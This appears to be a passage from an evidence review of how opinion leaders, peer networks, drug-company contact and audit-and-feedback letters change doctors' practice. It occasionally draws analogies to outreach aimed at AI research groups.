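Obstetricians agreed with the Canadian consensus statement on caesareans but did not change their practice much. In a trial published in 1991, Lomas and colleagues tested two ways of bringing practice into line with the statement, in 16 community hospitals with 76 doctors. *Clinician-centred interventions to increase vaginal birth after caesarean section (VBAC)* (Lundgren, Smith and colleagues, 2015) describes what each group did.

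Doctors in the eight control hospitals received the guideline once by post, with a letter urging them to follow it. Four other hospitals used audit and feedback. Each department agreed on its own criteria for a repeat caesarean, had the records of every woman with a previous caesarean checked against those criteria, and met every three months to discuss the results.

In each of the other four hospitals, colleagues chose an opinion leader by survey. The leader sent every doctor a binder containing the guideline, a list of studies and letters of support, and later sent two more sheets about points that worried colleagues. The leader also hosted a meeting with an outside expert. For a year, each leader kept up their usual teaching and informal conversations with colleagues and recorded them in a logbook.

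Over two years, 25% of eligible women in the opinion-leader hospitals had a vaginal birth, compared with 14% in the control hospitals and 12% in the audit and feedback hospitals. The overall caesarean rate fell only in the opinion-leader group, and Lomas and colleagues found no harm to patients that they could attribute to the programme.

An 11-point gain over a posted guideline is large, but it comes from four hospitals, and Flodgren and colleagues list this trial among five that did not analyse clustering correctly. The result is therefore less certain than the number of women suggests. The opinion-leader group had 739 eligible women, or about 185 per hospital. For illustration, if the intra-cluster correlation were 0.05, the standard correction would reduce this group to the equivalent of about 73 independent women, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about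 −1 to 23 points. With a correlation of 0.02, the interval would run from about 3 to 19 points.

The trial also can't separate the leader's effect from the effect of the material. Doctors in the opinion-leader hospitals received the binder, the extra sheets and the expert's talk, none of which the control group had. Flodgren and colleagues count the trial as "opinion leaders alone" in one comparison and as a package in another.

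Outside reviewers achieved little with the same problem in New York. Teams of doctors and nurses visited 45 hospitals, interviewed staff, examined records and reported what they found. Lundgren and colleagues report that vaginal births after a caesarean rose by 14.6% in these hospitals and by 12.7% in 120 hospitals without a review, a difference that was not significant. The reviews could have failed because the reviewers were strangers or because their role was more to judge care than to teach.

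### Heart attacks in Minnesota

*Effect of local medical opinion leaders on quality of care* (Soumerai, McLaughlin and colleagues, 1998) came closer to isolating the leader's contribution, because both groups of hospitals received figures on their own performance. The trial covered 37 community hospitals in Minnesota. The control hospitals received theirs by post. In the other 20, an opinion leader discussed the figures and the evidence with colleagues, in meetings and informally, and asked what was preventing change. The leaders also helped revise the hospitals' treatment protocols.

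The researchers compared patients admitted in the ten months before the programme with those admitted in a ten-month period afterwards. They wanted doctors to use three kinds of drug more often and lidocaine less often. Doctors gave lidocaine to prevent abnormal heart rhythms, although it could do harm.

| Treatment | Baseline in opinion-leader hospitals | Median change with opinion leaders | Median change with posted feedback |
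|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin for elderly patients | 77% | Up 13 points | Down 3 points |
| Beta-blockers | 49% | Up 31 points | Up 18 points |
| Clot-dissolving drugs for elderly patients | 73% | No increase | No benefit from leaders by comparison |
| Lidocaine | Not given | Down by about half | Down by about half |

The leaders' advantage was about 16 points for aspirin (p = 0.04) and 13 points for beta-blockers (p = 0.02). Without the control group, the leaders would have seemed responsible for the whole 31-point rise in beta-blocker use and for the decline of lidocaine, which doctors were abandoning anyway.

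Clot-dissolving drugs can save lives but are riskier for frail patients. Nearly two thirds of the eligible patients who did not receive them were over 85, had other severe illnesses or had arrived at least six hours after their symptoms began. Doctors may have had good reasons to withhold the drugs, so the real gap in care may have been smaller than it appeared.

Some of the leaders' effect may also have come through the new protocols, which the trial did not test separately. A protocol can change the care given by a doctor who never spoke to the leader, and it stays in force after the leader leaves. In a news report on the trial, *Opinion leaders positively influence AMI therapy*, the researchers limited their conclusion to cases where national guidelines and rigorous evidence clearly define the best practice.

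### Childbirth in Argentina and Uruguay

The largest effect comes from a trial of an intervention to change two habits in maternity hospitals. The protocol, *A cluster randomized controlled trial of a behavioral intervention* (Althabe, Buekens and colleagues, 2005), reports that birth attendants routinely performed episiotomies, cuts that widen the vaginal opening during birth, although the evidence supported using them only selectively. They also often failed to inject oxytocin after the birth to prevent heavy bleeding.

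The trial randomised 19 public hospitals. Simple randomisation of so few hospitals could easily have produced unbalanced groups, so the researchers chose at random among allocations that balanced the hospitals' existing practice, size and region. In each of the ten intervention hospitals, colleagues nominated a team of three to six birth attendants, drawn from residents, staff doctors, midwives and head obstetricians.

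The teams spent five days learning to appraise research, write guidelines and make one-to-one visits. They then trained and visited their colleagues and put reminders in labour wards, in surgical packs and on patients' records. Every month, they reported how often their hospital used oxytocin and episiotomy, and a regional coordinator met them to check progress. The programme lasted 18 months, longer than any other in the Cochrane review.

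Rome and colleagues report that oxytocin use rose by 67.5 percentage points relative to the control hospitals (95% confidence interval 38.9 to 87.1). Episiotomy use also fell, though by much less. Both improvements had lasted when the researchers measured them again 12 months after the programme ended.

Patients also benefited, which few outreach trials have shown. Bleeding of more than half a litre fell by 45% in relative terms (95% confidence interval 9% to 71%), and bleeding of more than a litre fell by 70% (16% to 78%).

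Oxytocin use had unusual room to improve. The researchers had planned for a rise from 10% to 50%, and a gain of 67.5 points is possible only if most women were not receiving the drug at first. One injection is also easier to adopt than a new way of managing a chronic disease. Episiotomy changed less, even with the same teams in the same hospitals, which suggests that the task mattered as much as the method. The hospitals also had training, visits, reminders, monthly figures and outside supervision at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the nominated colleagues contributed.

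### What the trials show together

Flodgren and colleagues reviewed 24 randomised trials, 20 of them from the United States and Canada. They calculated the median effect across outcomes within each trial that had usable data, and then took the median of those results across trials.

| Comparison | Trials | Median effect, percentage points | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any programme with opinion leaders against any control | 18 | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 |
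| Opinion leaders alone against nothing | 5 | 9.15 | −0.3 to 15 |
| Opinion leaders alone against one other intervention | 2 | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
| Opinion leaders plus other interventions against the same interventions | 5 | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |
| Opinion leaders plus other interventions against nothing | 10 | 10.25 | 0.6 to 15.75 |

The figure for opinion leaders alone is less reliable than it looks. Three of the five trials came from one group, led by Stross, in the 1980s. All three had a high risk of bias and did not handle clustering correctly. The fourth was the trial of faxed summaries on heart drugs. In the fifth, opinion leaders among nurses tried to reduce the use of epidurals, which many women in labour want whatever the nurses advise.

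The most useful estimate is probably the 7.1 points from trials in which both groups received the same other interventions, as Flodgren and colleagues suggest. Results still varied widely among these trials. In a Hong Kong hospital, opinion leaders improved the care of urinary catheters by 25 points more than a lecture alone, but the trial had only six wards. Another trial aimed to get surgeons and pathologists to examine enough lymph nodes to judge how far colon cancer had spread. An expert's lecture to both trial groups improved practice so much that the local opinion leaders may have had little room to improve it further.

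Cochrane's median for educational visits was 5.6 points, about half the figure for opinion leaders, but this does not show that colleagues persuade better than visitors. None of the pooled comparisons compared an opinion leader with a visiting educator, so the two medians come from different trials, with different tasks and baselines. Most of the opinion-leader trials took place in hospitals, where doctors work closely together, while most of the recent trials of visits took place in outpatient clinics. The interquartile ranges also largely overlap.

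The two kinds of programme overlap. Nineteen of the 24 trials combined leaders with other interventions such as feedback, reminders or workshops, and some leaders made detailing visits themselves. The trial in Argentina and Uruguay appears in both literatures because Rome and colleagues count it as academic detailing.

Bias is another concern, though it may not explain the difference. Flodgren and colleagues rated nine trials as having a high risk of bias and four as having a moderate risk. They included all of these in their analysis, whereas the main analysis of visits excluded high-risk trials. But the 11 low-risk trials had a median of 11.5 points, compared with 11.0 for the rest. The reviewers could not assess whether unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished.

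No trial reported costs, so a programme choosing between a colleague and a visitor has little evidence about which would change practice more for the same money. The hospital already pays an opinion leader's salary, but the survey, the training and the hours away from patients also cost money.

Better practice may also fail to help patients. In 16 Ontario hospitals, surgeons chose opinion leaders as part of a programme to improve operations for rectal cancer. Surgeons in the intervention group could invite an expert to assist in the operating theatre, and they received figures on their own results. The programme made little or no difference to how often the cancer returned locally or how many patients needed a permanent colostomy.

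### Experiments with networks of equals

Opinion-leader programmes rely on a few people having more influence than others. Centola, Becker and colleagues tested the opposite arrangement, in which everyone had the same number of contacts, in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors* (2023). They recruited 2,941 clinicians through a phone app and ran 84 sessions. Each session was designed for 40 people and used one of seven written cases.

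Each clinician read a case, estimated the patient's risk and chose a treatment. In 56 sessions, clinicians then twice saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous colleagues and could revise both answers each time. They never saw which treatments the others had chosen. In the other 28 sessions, clinicians had the same two chances to revise but saw nobody else's estimates.

The share of clinicians choosing the correct treatment rose by 7.3 percentage points in the networks and by 4.3 points among those working alone, so the colleagues' estimates added about 3 points. In their main results, Centola and colleagues test each rise separately but report no overall test of the difference.

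The gain was concentrated among the quarter of clinicians whose first risk estimates were the least accurate. Among them, correct treatment rose from 23% to 35% in the networks and from 25% to 32% in the control group. Clinicians who started close to the right answer revised their estimates less, which pulled the others towards them. But the two groups may not have been fully comparable. Men made up 63% of the clinicians in the networks and 74% of the controls, a gap that chance would rarely produce in groups this large.

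In an earlier experiment, *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021), 840 clinicians each watched a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, describing chest pain from the same script. The guideline called for immediate evaluation in an emergency department. At first, 22% of clinicians recommended this for the man and 14% for the woman. Among clinicians in the networks, the figure for the woman rose to 27%. Among those who reconsidered alone, it rose by only 3 points, which could easily be chance.

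By the end, the networks showed no significant difference between the two patients. With only seven sessions for each condition, the experiment could have missed a remaining gap, so this result doesn't establish equal treatment. The experiment also used one actor for each patient, so something other than race and gender may have affected the clinicians' answers.

Centola and colleagues warn that networks dominated by a few central people can amplify those people's errors. They base this on other research, because their own experiments did not include such a network. The concern is still reasonable for opinion leaders, who would spread a bad practice as well as a good one. The hospital trials limited this risk by promoting practices that research already supported.

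Simulated cases help isolate a cause because every clinician sees the same patient, the researchers know the recommended answer, and random assignment separates the effect of colleagues' estimates from the effect of thinking again. But these experiments lasted about eight minutes and paid clinicians for accurate answers. Clinicians revised their opinion of a case they had just seen, so the results do not show whether they would treat the next similar patient differently, especially a month later in a busy clinic.

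To defend the method, Centola and colleagues cite earlier studies in which clinicians' answers to simulated cases matched their decisions with real patients. Those studies support using a clinician's first answer as a guide to their usual care, but they are weaker evidence that a clinician who changes an answer after seeing other people's estimates will also treat patients differently.

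## Observational studies of drug-company visits and of spread between doctors

Unlike experiments with simulated cases, observational studies follow real prescriptions, sometimes millions of them, over several years. But nobody randomised the doctors in these studies, so the researchers needed another way to estimate what each doctor would have prescribed without the contact.

### Sales visits and hospital rules

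*Information from Pharmaceutical Companies and the Quality, Quantity, and Cost*, a systematic review, covered 29 studies of sales visits. Of these, 17 found only increases in prescribing of the promoted drug, and none found a decrease. These results are consistent, but drug companies have a strong incentive to visit the doctors most likely to prescribe their products. If they do, visited doctors would prescribe more of a promoted drug than unvisited ones even if the visits had no effect, which weakens the evidence that visits increase prescribing.

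Larkin, Loewenstein and colleagues (2017) looked instead at what happened when hospitals restricted the visits. Between 2006 and 2012, 19 academic medical centres (hospitals attached to medical schools) in five American states introduced restrictions at different times. The researchers compared the 2,126 doctors at these centres with 24,593 doctors in the same states who had similar backgrounds and prescribing habits, selected from the database of a company that manages prescription benefits (National Institute of Mental Health, *Prescribing Patterns Change Following Direct Marketing Restrictions*).

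They measured each drug's share of prescriptions within its class, such as sleep aids or antidepressants. Before the rules, the average promoted drug had a share of 19.3%. After the rules, that share fell by 1.67 percentage points relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 2.18), or 8.7% of its earlier level. Drugs that companies were not promoting gained 0.84 points on average.

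The study compares changes in prescribing, so constant differences between doctors at academic centres and other doctors don't bias the result, though it would be biased if a centre adopted strict rules because its doctors were already turning against expensive drugs. Rea (2017), in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps’ Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, quotes Larkin as saying that the study cannot definitively prove cause and effect. But a later review, *Mapping the Influence of Commercial Detailing on Prescribing Decisions*, credits the study with demonstrating "a direct causal link".

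The differences between centres give some evidence that the policies caused the change in prescribing. Prescribing changed significantly at 8 of the 11 centres that limited gifts and drug representatives' access and enforced their rules, but at only 1 of the 8 with weaker policies.

None of the centres banned sales visits completely, so the 1.67 points don't measure what would happen if visits stopped. The most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts, and some of the change may be due to the loss of free lunches, which were never part of academic detailing. In the interview *Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing Linked To Increase in Generic Drug Prescription*, Larkin said that more research was needed to find out which restrictions mattered most, and that the study did not show whether patients fared any better.

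The doctors switched from patented drugs to much cheaper generic drugs in the same class, so marketing seems to have sustained some prescriptions patients did not need. But restrictions can also delay useful drugs. *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice*, another systematic review, found slower uptake of new medicines where organisations or regions restricted marketing. Personal contact can change what experts do whether or not the message serves patients.

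### Tetracycline in four Illinois cities

The best-known study of how a practice spreads between doctors began as market research. Pfizer wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and sociologists at Columbia University turned the question into a study of how doctors adopt a new drug. Coleman, Katz and Menzel published the full account, *Medical Innovation*, in 1966. Their team interviewed 228 doctors in four small cities and asked whom they went to for advice and with whom they discussed their work. The team also searched prescription records to find when 125 general practitioners first prescribed tetracycline, an antibiotic launched in November 1953.

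The study became a standard example of social contagion, in which people take up a practice because others around them have done so. Later researchers mostly argued about how the contagion worked. In *Social Contagion and Innovation*, Burt (1987) used the study's data to ask whether doctors followed the colleagues they talked to or those in a similar position in the network, who might be their rivals.

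Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, questioned whether tetracycline had spread by contagion between doctors at all. The drug resembled antibiotics that doctors already used, had fewer side effects and cost the same, so they had little reason to seek reassurance from colleagues. Its first manufacturer, Lederle, also promoted it heavily, budgeting in the first year for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States, on top of visits and journal advertisements.

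The original interviewers had asked doctors where they heard about the drug. The table shows the main answers of 87 doctors who had adopted it.

| Source | First source | Last source before adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Sales representatives | 52% | 5% |
| Direct mail | 22% | 14% |
| Colleagues | 10% | 28% |
| Journal articles | 6% | 21% |
| Drug company periodicals | 3% | 21% |

Colleagues were the most common last source of information before doctors adopted tetracycline. Van den Bulte and Lilien's conclusion that colleagues were not a very important source holds for how doctors first heard about the drug, but not for this later stage. Doctors gave these answers from memory, and the last person a doctor spoke to may not have changed the decision.

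For a stronger test, Van den Bulte and Lilien modelled the chance that a doctor who had not yet prescribed tetracycline would start in a given month. In simplified form:

chance of starting = F(a·x + b·E)

x stands for the doctor's own characteristics, such as age and the number of journals received, and a for their weights. E is the share of the doctor's named colleagues who had started by the previous month, and F converts the total into a probability. If b is positive, doctors are more likely to start when more of their colleagues have started. Two versions of the model used named colleagues, and two used doctors in similar network positions.

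When marketing was left out, b was positive in all four versions. The odds that a doctor would start were two to three times as high if all of the doctor's colleagues had started as if none had. The researchers then added the amount of tetracycline advertising in three medical magazines, assuming that its influence faded by a quarter each month. With advertising included, some estimates of b were positive and others negative, and none was significant. Lederle's advertising predicted adoption in all four versions, though only weakly in one.

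However, the advertising figure was the same for every doctor in a given month and rose along with the number of colleagues who had adopted (correlations between 0.68 and 0.80). Its apparent effect could therefore reflect anything else that grew over those months, including talk that reached the whole town. The reanalysis gives good evidence that, within any one month, doctors with more adopting colleagues were not detectably quicker to start. Two earlier reanalyses, which controlled for changes over time in other ways, also found weak or no contagion. The evidence that marketing was the cause is less direct and depends largely on the history of Lederle's campaign.

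Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that their model might miss a moderate effect of colleagues. It does not distinguish between hearing about a drug and deciding that it is worth using, and colleagues may matter mainly for the decision.

### Why influence is hard to tell from similarity

Suppose two doctors are friends, and one starts prescribing a new drug in January and the other in March. The second may have copied the first, or they may have become friends because both like trying new treatments, in which case the second would have started in March anyway. Or the same sales representative may have visited one in January and the other in March. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote the sociologist Max Weber's example of people in a street who all put up their umbrellas because it has started to rain, not because they are responding to one another.

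Similarity alone can make doctors appear to influence each other strongly. Suppose half of all doctors are keen on new drugs and half are cautious, each doctor is friends only with others of the same kind, and no doctor influences another. Each month, 20% of the keen doctors who have not yet prescribed a particular new drug start prescribing it, compared with 2% of the cautious ones.

After three months, 49% of the keen doctors and 6% of the cautious ones have started prescribing. In the fourth month, a researcher who doesn't know which doctors are keen finds that doctors with about half their friends already prescribing are ten times as likely to start as doctors with hardly any friends prescribing. It looks as if the friends made the difference. Knowing who started first doesn't show whether they did, because some friends start before others in this example too.

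Shared exposure can have the same result even if all doctors are alike. If a growing sales campaign raises everyone's monthly chance of starting from 2% to 10%, doctors will be most likely to start in the later months, when more of their friends have already started.

Researchers can adjust only for the traits and campaigns they have measured. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) shows that influence, similarity and the effect of people's own traits generally cannot be separated in observational network data without strong assumptions. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to networks at random. Where that isn't possible, researchers can look for an event that changes one doctor's behaviour and could affect a colleague only through that doctor.

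### Payments to one doctor and prescribing by colleagues

*Drug Diffusion Through Peer Networks* (Agha and Zeltzer, 2019) used payments from drug companies as such events. It covered three new blood thinners, Eliquis, Pradaxa and Xarelto, from 2014 to 2016, using records from Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for over-65s. A public database lists what companies give each doctor and for which drug. About a third of family doctors and heart specialists received meals connected with a drug, usually during a sales visit. The median meal was worth $13. Fewer than 1% received fees for speaking or consulting, typically more than $2,000 at a time.

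Two doctors counted as colleagues if they had treated at least 11 of the same Medicare patients in 2013, before the study period. In an earlier survey, 82% of pairs of doctors who shared at least nine patients said they had an advice or referral relationship, which suggests this measure is reasonable.

The study compared each doctor's prescribing before and after a colleague received a payment, so any lasting enthusiasm for new drugs that the two might have shared cancels out. Agha and Zeltzer also compared doctors with others in the same specialty in the same quarter to remove national trends. The results hardly changed when they allowed prescribing of each drug to follow its own path over time in each hospital region, which would account for the effect of a local conference or advertising campaign.

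| Event | Average patients prescribed the drug per quarter | Extra patients per quarter | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor receives a fee | 5.94 | 0.37 | 6% |
| The doctor receives a meal | 1.11 | 0.06 | 5% |
| A colleague receives a fee | 1.12 | 0.02 | 1.8% |

The effect on each colleague is tiny, but a doctor who received fees had about 62 colleagues on average. Together, those colleagues would prescribe the drug to about 1.2 more patients in the sample per quarter, more than three times the paid doctor's own increase.

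Over the three years, payments of all kinds increased prescribing of the three drugs by an estimated 23%, and about a quarter of that increase came through colleagues. That share was limited because companies provided about 60 times as many meals as fees, and meals had no detectable effect on colleagues. Agha and Zeltzer point out in a summary for the economics website VoxEU that a hospital's limits on payments only partly protect its doctors from marketing, since it can still influence them through colleagues elsewhere.

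One weakness of the study is that doctors whose colleagues were about to receive their first fee were already increasing their use of the drug faster than others. Agha and Zeltzer assumed that this trend would have continued in a straight line, subtracted it, and found that prescribing rose above it after the fee. An effect of 1.8% is small enough for that assumption to matter. They also matched paid doctors with unpaid ones of the same specialty, region and experience and with a similar number of colleagues, and found a slightly larger effect.

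It is less clear how much of the effect was persuasion. A family doctor who renewed a heart specialist's prescription would count as influenced, and only 8% to 10% of the extra prescribing went to patients who had not taken any blood thinner in the previous year. The effect was also larger between doctors who shared more patients. But fees also affected doctors connected to the recipient only through a colleague, so paid doctors promoting the drug can't be the whole explanation. Doctors may also learn from what their colleagues prescribe. Machine-learning researchers have no shared patients, so practices could spread among them more slowly, unless reusing one another's code and evaluations has a similar effect.

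Agha and Zeltzer found no evidence that contact with drug companies made doctors better at choosing patients for blood thinners. Such an improvement would be expected if the contact educated doctors, as the companies argue. Each quarter in which a doctor received a company meal increased that doctor's prescribing of blood thinners of any kind by 1.7%, both for patients at high risk of bleeding and for those at lower risk. Among colleagues of paid doctors, prescribing to high-risk patients rose by an estimated 0.6%, too little to distinguish from no change.

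### Whom to contact first

Drug companies seem to consider well-connected doctors worth paying. Heart specialists made up 81% of the doctors who received fees, and within each specialty and region the doctors with the most colleagues were the most likely to receive them. But well-connected doctors may also see more patients, so companies might choose them for the prescriptions they write themselves rather than for their influence on colleagues.

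The number of colleagues a doctor is connected to is a crude guide to influence. Agha and Zeltzer estimate that a fee led to 0.028 extra patients per quarter for each colleague who shared many patients with the paid doctor, and 0.008 for each one who shared fewer. Ten close colleagues would therefore add as much prescribing as 35 more distant ones, so a programme that selected doctors only by their number of connections could overlook more influential ones.

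Doctors who adopt early are not necessarily the ones others follow. In the tetracycline data, doctors whom many colleagues named tended to adopt early, but Van den Bulte and Lilien found that the number of colleagues who named a doctor no longer helped predict adoption once the model included how many journals the doctor received. The doctors named most often may have adopted early just because they read more.

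Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found contagion between doctors after controlling for marketing. Its strength depended on how much the influencing doctor used the drug and on whether the recipient considered themselves an opinion leader. If that is right, people running an outreach programme should find out who already follows a practice regularly, as well as whom colleagues respect. But the study was observational, so unmeasured similarity between doctors could still explain part of the result.

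The results may also depend on whether the programme aims to increase a practice or reduce it. Agha and Zeltzer cite research suggesting that colleagues help to spread the use of new drugs but may not help to curb risky prescribing. A request to release fewer model weights might therefore spread less easily among AI researchers than a new testing tool.

None of these studies compared contacting a well-connected doctor first with contacting an ordinary one first. The randomised trials of opinion leaders don't answer this question either, because their pooled results compare programmes with a leader to programmes without one. A direct test would randomly assign hospitals or research groups to receive the same outreach, starting with either their best-connected members or members chosen at random, and measure what everyone else in the group does.

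## Randomised trials of feedback and letters to doctors

Visits and opinion leaders require an educator or a colleague to spend time with each doctor. Feedback can reach thousands of doctors by post or email, at little extra cost where a health system already records what each doctor does.

### The audit and feedback cycle

The organisers choose a practice and a standard for it, such as giving no antibiotics for acute bronchitis. They count how many of each doctor's cases met the standard over a fixed period, compare the figure with a target or with colleagues' results, and send the doctor the comparison, often with advice. The doctor then decides whether any gap is real and whether to act on it. A second audit shows whether practice changed and starts the next round.

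The method assumes that doctors don't already know how they are doing. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* notes that health professionals have a limited ability to assess themselves, and Adams and colleagues found that clinicians overstate how often they follow guidelines. According to *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*, learning of a gap in their performance can prompt people to act if they are motivated and able. Feedback can therefore fail because a doctor dismisses the figure, believing that his patients are sicker than his colleagues', or because he accepts it but doesn't know what to do differently.

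### What 292 trials found

Cochrane's latest review of audit and feedback, first published in March 2025, covers 292 randomised trials found in searches up to June 2020. Doctors received the feedback in 81% of the trials, and the usual targets were prescribing and test-ordering. The two averages given earlier, a median improvement of 2.7 percentage points and a weighted mean of 6.2, come from the 177 trials that compared feedback with a control group and measured the share of cases handled as desired.

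The mean is higher than the median because the largest successes pull it up. The interquartile range of 0.0 to 8.6 is also lopsided, extending 5.9 points above the median and only 2.7 below it.

A hospital planning one programme should expect an improvement of about 3 points, with roughly a one-in-four chance of no improvement. The mean is a better guide for a government that funds hundreds of programmes, because the government cares about the total gain, and a few large successes can make up for many programmes that achieve little. An organisation trying feedback on AI researchers for the first time would be in the hospital's position.

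Feedback alone may improve practice by less than 3 points, because programmes with more co-interventions tended to have larger effects. Cochrane rated 39% of the studies at high risk of bias and rated the certainty of the mean effect as moderate.

The review also reports an odds ratio of 1.47. An effect of that size would raise the share of cases in which doctors follow a recommendation from 50% to about 60%, but from 90% to only 93%, so there is little point in sending feedback about something that nearly everyone already does.

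The estimated effect has fallen with each edition quoted here. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* lists a median of 7 points in the 2003 edition, from 47 studies. A later edition with 140 trials found 4.3 points (interquartile range 0.5 to 16). Perhaps the early trials chose the easiest problems, or ordinary care has improved and left less room for feedback to help. Whatever the cause, the decline is a reason to plan around the lower figure.

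### Which features go with larger effects

Cochrane's reviewers compared trials that had a given feature with trials that lacked it, after adjusting for baseline performance and the number of co-interventions. Effects tended to be larger when the feedback:

- reported on the individual doctor instead of the team
- compared the doctor with top performers or a benchmark
- involved a local champion whom the doctor already knew
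- included interaction, not just a written report or a lecture
- came with help in using it and a plan of specific actions

Comparing doctors with the average of all their colleagues made no significant difference, and neither did the number of measures in the report or whether doctors helped to write the action plan.

These comparisons are between trials, and the features being compared were not assigned at random. A health system that can report on each doctor separately probably has better records, and perhaps better management, than one that can only report on teams, so its doctors might have improved more with any kind of feedback. The reviewers describe the analysis as exploratory.

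Feedback given more than once was associated with smaller effects, which the reviewers had not expected. *Repeated analyses of national clinical audit reports demonstrate improvements in feedback methods* notes that the earlier edition of the review had found the opposite. Repetition may not cause the smaller effects, since organisers may repeat feedback because a problem is hard to fix. Doctors may also stop reading the reports after the first few. Because the two editions disagree, this kind of comparison is weak evidence and does not justify concluding that one report is better than several.

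Trials that directly compare two kinds of feedback are more reliable. Cochrane found that these trials support including a peer comparison and designing reports so that doctors can identify the most important problems and act on them. Of the trials described earlier, the Minnesota heart attack trial supports involving a respected colleague, but the two Irish trials do not support adding a visit to discuss a posted report.

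### Prompts and peer comparison against antibiotics

Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested peer comparison and two other ways of discouraging antibiotic prescriptions for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which antibiotics do not help. The 18-month trial covered 248 clinicians in 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

With "suggested alternatives", the computer offered other treatments when a clinician entered one of these diagnoses. With "accountable justification", a clinician who still wanted to prescribe an antibiotic had to type a reason, which went into the patient's record. With peer comparison, clinicians learned from a monthly email whether they were among the top performers, meaning those with the lowest rates of inappropriate prescribing. Clinicians who were not top performers saw their own rate beside the top performers' rate.

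The researchers randomly assigned each practice to one of eight combinations of the three interventions, from none to all three. This factorial design let them test all three in a single trial. To test peer comparison, for example, they compared every practice that had it with every practice that did not, regardless of the other interventions. All the clinicians, including the control group, received some education about the guidelines at the start.

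| Intervention | Antibiotic rate at the start | Rate after 18 months | Change relative to control, percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | −5.0 (−7.8 to 0.1) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | −7.0 (−9.1 to −2.9) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | −5.2 (−6.9 to −1.6) |

Peer comparison and accountable justification worked, though some of the gain faded after the interventions ended. The five-point effect is about twice the median effect in the Cochrane review. The emails gave doctors their individual data and compared them with top performers, which are two of the features favoured in the review.

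Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control group, so the emails account for only about a third of the 16-point fall among the clinicians who received them. The introductory education and the clinicians' knowledge that their prescribing was under study may both have contributed to the control group's fall.

In the pilot for this trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, antibiotic prescribing for the same kind of diagnosis fell even more overall, from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, yet none of the three interventions had a significant effect on it. Some clinicians might have kept prescriptions out of this figure by recording a diagnosis that does justify antibiotics, such as sinusitis. That can't explain the whole decline, because prescribing for all respiratory infections combined also fell, from 38.7% to 24.2%.

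### Letters to high prescribers

Letters are cheaper than software and can cover a whole country. *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics* (Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues, 2016) used England's public prescribing data to find general practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their local area. It left out the most extreme practices, whose figures might have been errors, and randomised the remaining 1,581.

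On 29 September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to 3,227 general practitioners in half of these practices. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the trial, the letter told them that 80% of practices in their area prescribed fewer antibiotics per head than theirs.

The letter also suggested advising patients on self-care, giving a delayed prescription to use only if the illness persisted, and discussing the subject with colleagues. It came with a leaflet for patients. The control practices received nothing.

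Over the next six months, pharmacies dispensed 126.98 antibiotic items per 1,000 people in the letter group and 131.25 in the control group, after adjustment for each practice's patients and past prescribing. That is a relative reduction of 3.3% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 4.3%). Hallsworth and colleagues estimate that the letters prevented 73,406 prescriptions, or about 23 of the nearly 700 that each doctor who was sent a letter would otherwise have written. Printing and postage cost £4,335, or about 6p per prescription prevented, excluding staff time.

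The 3.3% is a relative change, so it isn't comparable with Cochrane's 2.7 percentage points. The data don't show which prescriptions were unnecessary, but the reduction came mostly from penicillins and macrolides, the antibiotics doctors usually give for coughs and sore throats. This suggests that the letter reduced unnecessary prescribing.

The trial needed a control group because the researchers had chosen practices for their high figures. Some of these practices would have had an unusual run of infections, and their figures would have fallen back towards the average anyway. Without a control group, a programme that writes only to outliers will therefore seem to work even if every recipient ignores the letter.

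The difference between the groups held steady for six months and almost vanished in April 2015, just after the control practices received the same letter. The letter may have worked on the control practices within weeks, or its effect on the first group may have worn off at about that time. The trial can't show which explanation is right, or whether the ranking, the sender or the suggested actions produced the effect. The effect was smaller in larger practices, perhaps because the data covered whole practices and a doctor with many partners could assume that someone else was responsible.

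The same trial tested posters and leaflets for patients, delivered to a random half of the practices that December. They had no significant effect over four months, and prescribing was slightly higher in those practices in the first month. A handout worked better in the California trial of diabetes drugs, but there selected patients received it just before an appointment.

Hallsworth and colleagues point out that anyone could send such letters, since the prescribing data are public. Gold, Ratajczak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* that the Chief Medical Officer now sends them to the highest prescribers every year. Published papers and model releases are public too, so an outside organisation could tell AI research groups how their safety documentation compares with that of similar groups. But it would not have the Chief Medical Officer's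 authority. It would also lack an advantage of a trial that gave reviewers at an AI conference feedback on their reviews, where the feedback came from the conference organisers.

Canadian trials have found effects of similar size. *Effect of Antibiotic-Prescribing Feedback to High-Volume Primary Care Physicians* reports one trial of 3,465 doctors in the top quarter for antibiotic prescribing. A single letter comparing the length of their prescriptions with their peers' reduced antibiotic prescribing by 5%.

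A later trial in Ontario randomised about 5,000 family doctors to test the effect of posted feedback on antibiotic prescribing to patients aged 65 and over. Schwartz and colleagues published it in the *BMJ* in 2024, and ReachMD's *Mailed Feedback And Antibiotic Prescribing In Older Adults* (2026) summarises it. After six months, doctors who had received feedback wrote 56.0 antibiotic prescriptions per 1,000 visits, compared with 59.4 in the control group, a relative reduction of about 5%. The results were similar at 12 months. Unnecessary prescriptions, long courses and the use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and encourage resistance, also fell.

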